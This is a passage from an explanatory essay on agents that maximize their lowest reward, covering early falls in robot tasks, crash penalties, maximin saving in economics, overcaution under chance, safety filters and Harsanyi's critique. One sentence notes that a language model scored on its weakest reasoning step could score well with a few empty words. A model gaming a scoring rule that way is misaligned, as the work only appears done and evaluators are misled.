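Tang and colleagues explain the Hopper's inactivity by the control cost, which they say typically determines its lowest reward. The default settings make that doubtful. The control cost is 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques, and each of the three torques lies between −1 and 1, so it is at most 0.003 per step. Drifting backward at one centimetre per second lowers the reward by 0.01, more than three times as much, so the forward speed probably matters more. In either case, doing nothing is a good way to keep the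 lowest reward high, because the robot starts almost at rest with a reward close to 1, and if it topples forward, its torso moves in the rewarded direction as it falls.

The control cost is a better explanation for Ant. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, this cost is 0.5 times the sum of eight squared torques, so it can reach 4 points per step, or four times the survival bonus. An Ant that hardly moves avoids it. The episode ends when its torso height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre, again with no separate penalty.

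Lunar Lander, by contrast, penalizes crashes. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* lists an additional reward of −100 for a crash and +100 for a safe landing. After a crash, the task's source code, Klimov and Pierré's *lunar_lander.py*, replaces the last step's reward with −100 instead of adding to it. It does the same if the lander leaves the screen sideways. The worst reward in an episode that ends either way is therefore at most −100.

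Most other rewards in the task are small by comparison. The reward for each step depends mainly on changes in the lander's distance from the pad, speed and tilt. In free fall under the default gravity, the gain in speed lowers the reward by about 2.7 points per step, and running the main engine at full power lowers it by another 0.3. The worst reward in a controlled descent can therefore be only a few points below zero, but sudden changes in speed or tilt would lower it. This fits the cautious flying that Tang and colleagues observed.

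| Task | How the agent fails | Reward for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso too low or too tilted | No separate penalty |
| Ant | Torso too low or too high | No separate penalty |
| Lunar Lander | Crash or exit from the side of the screen | −100 |

The likely explanation is that an agent with a minimum objective avoids a bad ending only if the ending itself brings a low reward. This is an inference from the scoring rules, and Tang and colleagues did not test it. The comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in much more than the penalty. A direct test would add a −100 penalty for falling in Hopper, remove the −100 penalty from Lunar Lander, and retrain both agents.

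The results for robots trained to maximize their highest reward give this explanation some support. Those robots also fell early, and their objective also counted the survival bonus only once. The Hopper and Ant that moved steadily were trained with objectives that added up the bonus over time.

The learning algorithm may also have contributed. When a step ends the episode, its target value is just the reward received. When the episode continues, TD3 uses the lower of two estimates of the future, and if that estimate is too low, it lowers the minimum. Ending the episode would then look better than continuing, even when the two are equally good. As the previous section showed, the undiscounted update can also get stuck on estimates that are too low.

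The reward for a fall depends on the version of the environment. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, several simulated robots used to receive the healthy bonus on every step, even when they were unhealthy. From version 5 they receive it only while healthy. If rewards are summed, this lowers a Hopper's score by 1 point when it falls, which hardly matters over hundreds of steps. If the score is the minimum reward, the change matters more, because the reward for the step on which the robot falls is now 1 point lower. That reward can be the lowest of the episode unless the robot is falling forward fast enough to make up the difference. Tang and colleagues do not name the version they used. If it was an earlier one, falling did not reduce their robots' reward.

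### When a terminal reward stops the agent from quitting

A terminal reward q, given for the way the episode ends, counts as one more reward in the minimum. Let h be the lowest reward so far, and let F be the lowest reward still to come if the agent goes on, including the terminal reward at the end. Stopping now gives a floor of min(h, q), so the agent stops when

min(h, q) > the expected value of min(h, F).

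If the two sides are equal, the agent has no preference. If ending carries no penalty, the left-hand side is h and the right-hand side is at most h.

Suppose the agent's lowest reward so far is 5, and continuing is certain to bring a reward of 3 and nothing lower. If quitting gives a reward of 4, the agent quits, because its lowest reward will then be 4 instead of 3. If quitting gives 2, it continues. To deter quitting, a penalty therefore has to be lower than the worst reward the agent would get by staying.

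Raising the terminal reward above the lowest earlier reward has no effect. If the lowest earlier reward is 5, terminal rewards of 5 and 1,000 both leave the minimum at 5. In Lunar Lander, the +100 for a safe landing cannot raise the minimum, so only the −100 for failing affects the agent. If the agent could hover until time ran out without receiving a new lowest reward, an objective based only on the minimum would give it no reason to land.

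When later rewards are random, the necessary penalty depends on how much of the task is left. Return to rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose h is 0.5. The agent can stop now and receive q, or commit to n more steps, after which the episode ends without a terminal reward. The expected floor from going on is

(1 − 0.5^(n+1))/(n + 1).

| Steps left | Expected floor from going on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
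| 3 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.010 |

With one step left, the agent keeps going if q is below 0.375, but with 100 steps left, q has to be below about 0.01. A penalty that works near the end of a task may therefore be too weak at the start.

A moderate penalty also stops working once the agent has received a reward as low as the penalty. If the penalty for quitting is −10 and the lowest reward so far is −12, quitting leaves the minimum at −12, so the penalty no longer deters the agent. The safe choice is to set the penalty q at or below the lowest reward the task can produce.

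The final penalty should apply only to failures. If success and failure both end with −100, and no other reward is as low, then the worst reward in every finished episode is −100, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

The size of the penalty matters when the agent cannot rule out failure. Suppose one policy has a floor of 5 but fails 2% of the time, and another has a floor of 1 and fails 1% of the time. If a failure scores −100, their expected floors are 2.9 and −0.01, so the agent prefers the first. If a failure scores −1,000, they are −15.1 and −9.01, so it prefers the second. Any large penalty will keep the agent from quitting on purpose, but its size determines how much of the ordinary floor the agent gives up to make failure less likely.

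### Tasks where the fault cannot arise

Agents that decide when they are finished have the most room to stop early. For example, a language model scored on its weakest reasoning step may do well by answering in a few empty words. Ending early has no advantage in three kinds of task.

In some tasks, such as the small grids that Nägele and colleagues used, every episode has the same length, so every policy receives the same number of rewards. A time limit alone doesn't ensure this, because it sets only the maximum length. Hopper has a time limit of 1,000 steps, and its agent still fell early. But users can switch off the rule that ends the episode after a fall, so that every episode runs to the limit. In version 5, a Hopper lying still on the ground would then receive about 0 on every remaining step, compared with about 1 for a Hopper standing still.

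Other tasks require the agent to reach a destination. A network route that stops halfway delivers no data, however fast its links are, so only complete routes should be compared. Similarly, an episode in the grid of Tang and colleagues ends only at the goal. But the task must also prevent the agent from putting off its arrival forever. In the earlier example where waiting at B earned 8 and leaving earned 5, an agent maximizing its minimum reward would wait indefinitely. A time limit with a low score for not arriving prevents this.

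Finally, a task may give the worst possible reward for failure. Wang and colleagues' self-driving car gets −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so crashing can never raise its worst reward. This is enough to make an agent avoid failure when it can. But if every policy eventually fails, every episode has the same worst reward, and the agent has a reason to last longer only if a discount makes later failures count for less.

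## Why a temporary loss is refused

An agent that cannot end its episode early still has to decide whether to accept a bad step in exchange for better ones later. Suppose it can carry on as it is and get b at every step, or invest and get d for one step and g at every step after that. The worst reward from investing is the lower of d and g, so if d is below b, the agent declines to invest, however large g is. For example, it prefers rewards of 5, 5, 5, 5 to 4, 9, 9, 9, and would still do so if each 9 were a million.

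Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they asked how much each generation should save if the aim is to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible. Generations take the place of time steps, and consumption takes the place of reward. Suga and Udagawa (2008), in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, use a model that goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta. Each generation inherits capital K, consumes an amount c and invests the rest. Every unit invested becomes R units for the next generation, which therefore inherits

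K′ = R(K − c).

Let R be 2 and let the first generation inherit 100. If it consumes 50, the other 50 grow back to 100, and every later generation can do the same. If it consumes only 40, the next generation inherits 120, and from then on everyone can consume 60. The first generation would give up 10 so that every later generation could gain 10. A maximin planner refuses this trade because it lowers the smallest amount any generation consumes from 50 to 40.

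No other plan has a floor above 50 either. Capital doubles with each generation, so a unit consumed t generations from now uses up only 1/2^t units of today's capital. Total consumption, costed in this way, cannot exceed the initial stock:

c0 + c1/2 + c2/4 + ... ≤ 100.

If every generation consumes at least m, the left-hand side is at least 2m, so m is at most 50. It reaches 50 only when every generation consumes exactly 50, so the constant plan is the only maximin plan.

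| First generation consumes | Each later generation consumes | Minimum | Total over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 49 | 51 | 49 | 508 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 580 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 420 |

The third and fifth rows have the same minimum, so investing 10 and squandering 10 are equally bad by this measure, although investing leaves every later generation with 60 and squandering leaves them with 40.

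The more productive investment is, the more a society gives up by refusing a temporary loss. If R were 100, the society could consume 99 forever. A maximin planner would still refuse to consume 98 once, even though doing so could raise all later consumption to 198.

A planner who maximizes a discounted sum of consumption prefers 40 followed by 60 forever to a constant 50 whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. But this planner can sacrifice early generations too much. Over ten generations with no discount, the highest total comes from consuming nothing for nine generations and 51,200 in the tenth. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, find a similar pattern in a richer model with education and capital. When the economy is so productive that the sum of utilities is infinite, a utilitarian planner who compares the growing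 totals would almost starve the early generations. They find the maximin plan, which gives everyone equal utility, much more appealing.

### When a dip costs nothing

An agent that maximizes its minimum reward will still accept a temporary loss if that prevents a larger one later. Suppose a robot can earn 5, 5, 5 and then 0 when its battery dies, or 5, 3, 5, 5 by stopping to recharge. It will recharge, because its lowest reward is then 3 instead of 0.

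A dip also doesn't lower the score if it stays above a low that the agent can't avoid. Suppose a drought will hold the third generation's consumption at 30 whatever anyone else does. The lowest consumption is then 30 whether the first generation consumes 50 or 40, so the investment no longer affects the score. Whether the society invests depends on how the planner breaks ties.

Sometimes the unavoidable low is a limit on what the economy can keep up in the long run. Ha-Huy and Nguyen (2019), in *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion*, study economies in which extra capital may add less and less to output. For example, let a society with capital k produce 20√k, which it divides between consumption and the next generation's capital. The highest consumption it can sustain is 100, with a capital stock of 100 and an output of 200. (Economists call this stock the golden rule level.)

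Ha-Huy and Nguyen prove that a society at or below the golden rule level has only one maximin plan, which is to keep its capital constant. A society above that level has infinitely many. For example, a society that starts with 144 units produces 240, and its first generation can consume anything from 100 to 140 without lowering the floor, because every later generation can still consume 100.

*Accounting for Sustainability* (Cairns 2011) gives a similar example of a fishery whose stock S grows at the rate S(1 − S). Growth is highest at a stock of ½, where it equals ¼, so no larger harvest can continue forever. If the stock starts above ½, the fishers can take more than ¼ for a while and then let the harvest fall to ¼. Their worst harvest is no lower than if they had taken ¼ all along, and their early catches are larger.

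### Poor societies that stay poor

Below the golden rule level, the result is much harsher. In the same example, a society that starts with 25 units of capital produces 100. Under maximin, every generation consumes 75 and passes on 25. If the first five generations consumed 70 instead, capital would grow to about 108, and every later generation could consume at least 100. Maximin forbids this because each of those five generations would consume 5 units less.

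The HET Website's guide *Intertemporal Justice* traces the zero-saving result to Jan Tinbergen (1960) and Robert Solow (1974). Simmons's *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (1975) gives the usual summary, that an economy starting in poverty is "doomed to poverty". The argument assumes that each generation cares only about its own consumption and that population and technology stay the same.

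Changing those assumptions changes how much each generation saves, but the planner still won't lower the floor for the sake of growth. If the population grows, each generation saves enough to keep capital per person constant. If the first generation expects a windfall, it saves less. For example, if the linear economy will receive an extra 100 units of capital in the second generation, the first generation can consume 75 and pass on only 50, because the windfall brings the stock to 150, which supports consumption of 75 forever.

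Solow also studied economies that depend on a finite resource. Hamilton (1995) credits him with proving that a path of maximal constant consumption exists. To follow such a path, a society has to build up other capital as the resource shrinks. Maximin therefore permits a lot of investment when that investment replaces something the society is losing.

Ha-Huy and Nguyen conclude that maximin sacrifices efficiency for equality. Cairns had already argued, against earlier critics who warned of a "poverty trap", that the maximin plan is efficient in the economist's sense, because nobody in the future can gain unless someone in the present loses. The two papers use "efficient" differently, and both points hold in the linear economy. The first generation would lose 10 by accepting the temporary loss, but refusing it lowers the total over ten generations by 80.

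### What changes when parents care about their children

Arrow (1973) gave each generation some concern for its descendants. In Suga and Udagawa's statement of the theorem, a generation's welfare is the utility of its own consumption plus the weighted utilities of a fixed number of generations after it, with weights that never increase with distance. If investment is productive enough to outweigh the lower weights, consumption under the maximin plan follows a sawtooth pattern in which it rises for a few generations, drops back to its starting level and rises again.

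For example, suppose that in the linear economy with 100 units of capital, utility is the natural logarithm of consumption and each generation gives its children's utility a weight of two-thirds. Under the maximin plan, consumption then alternates between 45 and 60, while capital alternates between 100 and 110. The first generation's welfare is 6.54, compared with 6.52 if everyone consumed 50. It accepts a dip from 50 to 45 because its welfare includes part of its children's gain. HET Website quotes Arrow as doubting that such a pattern "corresponds to any intuitive idea of justice".

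Suga and Udagawa credit a second difficulty to Dasgupta (1974). Once the first generation has consumed 45, the second inherits 110. Under the original plan, the second generation then consumes 60 and the third consumes 45. But a planner who started afresh at this point, considering only the second generation and its successors, would choose 49.5 for the second and 66 for the third. This would raise the lowest welfare among those generations from 6.54 to 6.70.

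Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best today but no longer best tomorrow, even though nothing unexpected has happened. If every generation makes a new plan, consumption grows by 10% a generation, from 45 to 49.5 to 54.45. The society escapes poverty, but the first generation gave up 5 units expecting its children to consume 60, and its welfare is 6.41, lower than if everyone had consumed 50.

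Dasgupta looked for savings rates that no generation would want to change, given the rate the next one will choose. Even so, Simmons explains, a different plan might make some generations better off and none worse off.

Guillermo Calvo (1978) objected to how Arrow and Dasgupta modelled families. According to HET Website, each generation in Calvo's version cares about its children's whole welfare, which includes their concern for their own children, and so on. Plans in this version can be time-inconsistent but need not be, and Calvo proved that a standard growth model has a consistent solution. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, also found that the best plan may or may not be time-consistent in a society with nonlinear technology and conflicting preferences over time.

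In these models the inconsistency arises because one generation's welfare depends on what a later one consumes. It doesn't arise in the plain linear economy. After consuming 50, the society has 100 units again and faces the same choice as before, so a planner who starts afresh makes the same decision. Similarly, an agent will keep refusing to invest if it knows what its actions will do and its reward at each step depends only on that step.

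### Why Rawls treated saving separately

Rawls saw where maximin leads when applied to saving and rejected it. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, quote his verdict that it would mean "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances". (Their own proposal adds a discounted sum to the minimum.)

Rawls instead proposed a separate "just savings principle", which Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, describes as having two stages. While a society is still building just institutions, it must save, at a low rate when it is poor and a higher rate as it grows richer. Once those institutions are secure, net saving can fall to zero. The savings principle takes priority over the principle that favours the least advantaged, so a society may not raise the living standards of its poorest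 members by using up what future generations need to keep their institutions just.

Rawls never specified the saving rates. He also had trouble explaining why people who don't know which generation they belong to would agree to save at all. Fair cooperation normally involves an exchange, but later generations cannot repay earlier ones. He first treated the people choosing the principles as representatives of family lines who care about their descendants. Later he suggested that they would choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. Picchio defends this later approach but argues that it leads to a principle that requires continual growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

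A single agent collects the return on its own investments, so it does not have the problem of repayment. But maximizing its worst reward over time makes it behave like a society in which the first generation can never be repaid.

### The maximin level as a gauge

Cairns defends maximin as a way to measure sustainability. To sustain something is to hold it up from below, so what a society sustains is the lowest level of well-being it will ever have. Its maximin level is the highest such minimum it could achieve with its present resources, and this measures how much it can sustain. In the linear economy, the maximin level is K/2. It starts at 50, rises to 60 if the first generation invests 10, and falls to 40 if that generation squanders 10. As a measure, the maximin level distinguishes two plans that have the same minimum.

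Critics say that maximin traps the poor. Cairns replies that growth requires a sacrifice from people who are already poor, and that advocates of growth rarely say how much sacrifice is acceptable. Cairns argues that anyone who wants growth should include it explicitly in the objective, for example by specifying how well-being should rise over time. This demand is reasonable, but in making it Cairns concedes that a society whose only goal is to maximize its lowest level of well-being will not choose to grow.

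Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2021), in *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, are similarly cautious about the goal, suggesting that equality between generations may not be the right criterion for sustainable development, though they use it as a benchmark. The maximin plan in their model also involves a great deal of investment. A rich country and a poor one have the same technology, with diminishing returns, and the planner wants to sustain the highest possible total consumption. Capital is more productive in the poor country, so the planner keeps consumption there as low as possible and invests the rest of its output. The rich country consumes enough to hold the total steady, and the two countries eventually converge.

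The poor country's loss does not lower the minimum, because the planner scores only the total. If the planner also dislikes inequality within a generation, the poor country sacrifices less, but the plan can sustain only a lower level of welfare.

### Building growth into the minimum

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre acknowledge that some readers may find their maximin version of sustainability too stark because it rules out progress, so they also study plans in which welfare must grow at a fixed rate. In the linear economy, the first generation can consume 50 under plain maximin. This falls to 49 if consumption must grow by 2% per generation, to 45 at 10%, to 40 at 20%, and to zero at 100%. The planner accepts this early loss only because someone chose the growth rate in advance.

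The discounted minimum that shrinks the rewards themselves has the same effect, because positive rewards must then grow over time to keep their discounted value constant. With γ = 0.9, the best plan in the linear economy starts at about 44.4 and grows by about 11% per step, so an agent trained with this objective would invest.

The agent might invest far too much, though. HET Website describes a father who applies this kind of discount to his descendants' welfare. The discounted welfare of his most distant descendants is close to zero, so he consumes nothing and leaves everything to the far future. In the linear economy, the objective can't rank plans when γ is 0.5 or less, because the required growth is then at least as fast as capital can grow and every possible plan scores 0.

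### When an agent's task resembles the economy

The refusal to invest carries over from these models to an agent only if the agent can maintain its current reward without investing and cannot quit. A society can consume 50 forever because its capital renews itself, but a robot with a draining battery cannot maintain its reward this way. If the linear economy could end after one generation, the maximin plan would be to consume all 100 units and stop. A fixed time limit makes little difference. Over ten generations, the best plan is still constant consumption, at about 50.05 per generation.

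The agent refuses a temporary loss only if the loss makes the reward for some step the lowest of the episode. If another source of reward offsets the loss, as the rich country's consumption does, the agent can invest freely. The loss also disappears if one step is long enough to include both the loss and enough of the return, because the agent sees only the combined reward. According to the HET Website, Edmund Phelps and John Riley (1978) did something similar by letting generations overlap, so that people who save when young get some of the money back when they are old, and net saving need not be zero.

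Finally, the agent has to know what will happen if it does not invest. Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, proved that a maximin society saves at least as much when future technology is uncertain as when it is certain. For example, suppose a storm may destroy a fifth of the capital the second generation is about to inherit. A planner who wants the highest floor in the worst case lowers the first generation's consumption from 50 to about 44.4, which keeps later consumption at 44.4 even if the storm comes. An agent that maximizes its expected floor would do the same only if the chance of a storm were above five in nine. At lower odds, it would consume 50.

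## Why chance makes the agent overcautious

The storm could strike only once, but when chance affects every step, the expected floor falls as the episode gets longer, as it did earlier for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes the expected floor will therefore give up more and more reward for steadiness.

Suppose that under one policy, each reward comes independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares this policy with one that always earns 2.6.

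| Steps | Varied: expected total | Varied: expected minimum | Dull: total | Dull: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3.46 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 500 | 2.49 | 260 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.76 | 2,600 | 2.6 |

The agent chooses the varied policy for a 10-step run and the dull one for a 100-step run, with the switch at a run length of about 75 steps. In the 100-step run, it gives up almost half of the expected total, even though a single draw from the varied policy exceeds 2.6 more than 99% of the time.

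The agent is overcautious because it maximizes the expected minimum, which ordinary variation between steps lowers. For normally distributed rewards, the expected minimum is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on the number of steps. It is 1.54 for 10 steps, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Over 100 steps, the agent would accept a drop of 2.5 points in its average reward to remove one point of standard deviation, while an agent maximizing the sum would accept no drop. The agent is not averse to risk in the usual sense, since it would choose a coin toss between a minimum of 0 and a minimum of 11 over a guaranteed minimum of 5.

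These figures assume the draws are independent. If the weather shifts every reward in an episode by the same random amount, and the shifts average to zero across episodes, the expected floor stays at 5 however long the episode lasts. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second meets far fewer than 100 separate gusts of wind in that second, so treating each step as an independent draw overstates the effect.

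The training method also affects how cautious the agent is. The running-minimum conversion of Nägele and colleagues is designed to maximize the true expected floor, which is 3.46 over 10 steps. The minimum Bellman equation overestimates this floor at about 3.72, which makes the agent slightly bolder. An agent that maximizes the minimum of its expected rewards, as in the wind experiment of Tang and colleagues, would value the varied policy at 5 and never choose the dull one.

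Many real risks are rare and severe. Suppose that at each step a policy earns 10, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 0. Its expected worst reward over T steps is 10 × 0.999^T, which is 9.90 for 10 steps, 9.05 for 100 and 3.68 for 1,000. If there are 693 steps or more, the agent prefers a policy that always earns 5.

### Episodes without an end

If the episode never ends, the agent is certain to receive that 0 eventually. The same is true of any low reward that has a fixed, positive chance of occurring at each step, so the expected floor is the worst reward the policy can produce. A policy that earns 0 once in a million steps then ties with one that earns 0 half the time. Normally distributed rewards have no lowest possible value, so the floor of the varied policy falls without limit, and the agent prefers earning −1,000 at every step.

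The tie depends on the chance of failure staying fixed. If an agent can move away from a hazard, so that its chance of failure starts at 1% and halves at every step, the chance that it ever fails is below 2%, and this policy can still score higher than a worse one.

In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) raise a related problem for safety limits that an agent must never break. When moves involve chance, most states carry some probability of a violation, so they conclude that the expected worst cost is not useful for enforcing such limits. One remedy they describe is to score a violation as 1 and everything else as 0, which makes the expected worst cost equal to the probability of ever breaking the limit.

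Scoring only violations also removes the error from averaging too early. If the current cost is 1, the worst cost is 1 whatever happens next. If it is 0, the worst cost is the worst future cost. In both cases, averaging before the comparison gives the same result as averaging after it. But if the chance of a violation at every step stays above some fixed limit greater than zero, the probability of at least one violation over an endless episode is still 1 for every policy.

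### Steering away from danger

Safety engineers have long maximized the lowest safety margin over the whole future. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the standard controller for this, which at each instant steers the system as directly away from failure as the controls allow.

For example, suppose a robot starts 2 metres from the left wall of a corridor 10 metres wide, and its margin is the distance to the nearest wall. Its smallest margin over the whole episode cannot exceed 2 metres, because the starting position counts. But at each new position the controller maximizes only the smallest margin from then on, and from 3 metres out it can keep a margin of 3. So the robot moves to the centre line, 5 metres from both walls, and stays there, never collecting a parcel 1 metre from the wall.

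The robot settles in the safest place it can reach without temporarily reducing its clearance, so the centre line may not be the safest place in the building. If a narrow door leads to a hall with 20 metres of clearance, the robot stays in the corridor, because going through the door would cut its clearance from 5 metres to half a metre.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) says the optimal safe policy may be "overly conservative" because it allows no decrease in safety, even when the system starts far from danger. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) also says this policy is often too restrictive to use as a filter on another controller's commands.

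The usual solution is to let an ordinary controller do the task and use the safety controller only near the edge of the safe region. Ganai et al. and Wang et al. both describe this arrangement, which engineers call a safety filter or shielding. A monitor checks whether the system could still stay safe after the proposed action and, if not, replaces it with the safest available action. The robot in the corridor can then fetch its parcel, provided a margin of 1 metre is enough.

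Switching abruptly between two controllers can make a robot jerk back and forth at the boundary. Filters based on control barrier functions avoid this by using the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

### How much performance a filter costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy an agent can learn under an ideal safety filter gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. An ideal filter steps in only when an action would take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. A policy that sometimes fails might still get more reward. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and by the end performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

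The proof assumes that such a filter exists and that training starts inside the safe region. In practice, engineers often know that region only approximately, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a filter whose region is too small can hurt performance.

In tests on robots, the loss in task success is small in some cases and large in others. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a shield to a robot policy that acts on images and instructions. Collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, while task success went from 62.93% to 61.38%. The difference in task success was not statistically significant, but the true change could still be more than three percentage points. The share of episodes that succeeded safely rose from 29.35% to 50.43%.

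How a filter is designed can matter more than whether one is used. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), real robots succeeded about 80% of the time with or without a filter that keeps them on their planned path. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher with this filter than with one based on a control barrier function. The barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into situations unlike those in its training data, and the policy had trouble recovering.

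A robot's response after an intervention also affects the result. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses under the same safety margin. Retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Small corrections that stayed close to the original command left considerably more danger, with no measurable gain in success. So moving away from danger briefly can help a task, even though a margin-maximizing controller does it all the time.

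Filters can intervene often even when a human is controlling the robot. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter changed 8.45% of an operator's eligible commands in one setup and 26.78% in another. These rates partly reflect how long the robot worked near the boundary, so they do not measure lost performance.

An agent can also avoid failure without finishing its task. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three driving policies to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery simulated road. None collided in any of ten runs, but they reached the target beyond the obstacle, without leaving the road or turning too far, in 100%, 70% and 90% of the runs. The policy that always finished kept the largest predicted safety margin, and the one that finished least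 often kept the smallest, so more safety did not mean less success here. However, ten runs is a small sample, and all three policies also received a reward for reaching the target.

The agents with these losses also had a task to complete. An agent that only maximizes its worst reward can lose far more, as happened with the robots that stopped moving and fell over.

### Harsanyi's traveller

Long before these experiments, Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin leads to absurd choices. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying out the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having a poor job. Maximin therefore requires the person to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much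 better the Chicago job would be.

Harsanyi says the same reasoning would prevent anyone from ever crossing a street, driving over a bridge or getting married. The underlying fault is that an outcome with a tiny probability can completely determine the decision. Someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain, even if they never think about probabilities. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when it yields about the same expected utility as maximizing expected utility directly.

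The traveller's mistake is to judge a choice by its worst possible outcome, whereas an agent with a minimum objective judges an episode by its lowest reward, or floor. Suppose the New York job gives a reward of 3 per week, the Chicago job gives 8, and a crash gives −1,000 and ends the episode. If the single flight to Chicago has a one in 100,000 chance of crashing, the Chicago job has an expected floor of about 7.99, compared with 3 for the New York job. An agent that maximizes its expected floor therefore takes the flight, because it weighs the crash by its probability.

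But if the Chicago job requires a flight every week for ten years, the chance of a crash over 520 flights is about 0.52%, and the expected floor falls to 2.77, so the agent stays in New York. Under the sum objective it would still go, since its expected total is about 4,144 in Chicago and 1,560 in New York. Each flight adds to the risk, while the minimum counts the better pay only once. In a long episode, an agent that takes probabilities into account can therefore still make the choice that Harsanyi ridiculed.

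Harsanyi's objection applies in full to an agent that plans for the worst moment of the worst possible episode. Such an agent would never board the plane if a fatal crash were among the possibilities it considered. Many safety controllers plan this way. Ganai and colleagues note that Hamilton-Jacobi methods plan for the worst disturbance, such as the strongest wind, and that the results can be excessively conservative.

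Engineers can avoid this paralysis by limiting the strength of the disturbances they plan for. A limit on wind speed, for example, leaves a freak storm out of the calculation. Whoever sets that limit has to decide which events are too unlikely to count, which supports Harsanyi's point that nobody can avoid judging probabilities.

Another of Harsanyi's examples involves no uncertainty. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough medicine for only one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin requires giving the medicine to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. This objection depends only on how the minimum is calculated, so it also applies to time steps. An agent with one spare unit of energy will use it to raise its worst reward slightly, even if the same unit could greatly improve a better moment.

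### The price of max-min fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how large such losses can be. Their price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total utility that a group gives up by choosing a fair allocation. Under max-min fairness, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, the price for n people is at most

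1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| People | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 99 | 96% |

The bound requires that the highest utility a person could reach if the group put them first is the same for everyone. It also requires that the group can choose any mixture of two possible allocations, such as the halfway point between them.

The worst case can also arise with time steps in place of people. For example, an agent might have one battery charge for an episode of 99 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A full reward uses one-fiftieth of the battery at each of the 50 easy steps and the whole battery at each of the 49 hard steps. Smaller rewards use proportionally less. If the agent spends the whole charge on the easy steps, its total reward is 50. To make its lowest reward as high as possible, it has to get a reward of 0.02 at every step, for a total of 1.98.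 This is a 96% loss, which is exactly the bound.

Many agents do not meet the conditions for the 11% limit on the loss for two people. An agent that must choose between whole plans may have no way to mix them. Suppose it has three plans, which bring rewards over two steps of 0.01 and 0.01, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. The agent picks the first plan because its worst reward is the highest, and loses 98% of the possible total. Tossing a coin between the other two plans would give each step an expected reward of 0.5, but every episode would still include a reward of 0.

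The bound also fails when opportunities are unequal. In the linear economy, where later generations can consume far more than earlier ones, the maximin plan gives up 99% of the highest possible total over ten generations. The formula's upper limit for ten people is 67%.

### When one failure is final

The best defence of this caution is that some failures are irreversible. Oh and colleagues point out that much of safe reinforcement learning limits only the expected harm from failures, which still permits rare catastrophes. They argue that when a single safety violation would be catastrophic, the agent should have no chance of committing one.

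An ordinary sum of rewards can give too little weight to such a failure. An agent that earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, can expect future rewards worth 100 points in total. If destroying itself loses the agent only those rewards, it will accept a 0.5% risk of destruction to gain one extra point, because the expected loss is half a point. The designer could add a large penalty for destruction, but would have to know how large to make it.

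Maximizing the worst reward is exactly the right goal when only failures count. For example, the self-driving car that gets −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise tries to make a crash as unlikely as possible. In this case, the agent is also right to be more cautious on longer tasks, because a one-in-a-million risk of failure per step adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a million steps.

However, zero risk is possible only if some policy can rule out failure. Oh and colleagues achieve zero risk by assuming bounded disturbances and a safe starting point. Where neither assumption holds, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept and in exchange for what.

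The defence also covers only failures that cannot be undone. In the example at the start of this section, the varied policy's expected worst reward over 100 steps is about 2.5, after which its rewards go back to averaging 5. The loss is temporary, yet the agent gives up 240 points to avoid that one low reward. The minimum treats a temporary dip and a fatal crash the same way, so the agent can distinguish which matters only by the reward scale.

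## Why nothing above the floor counts

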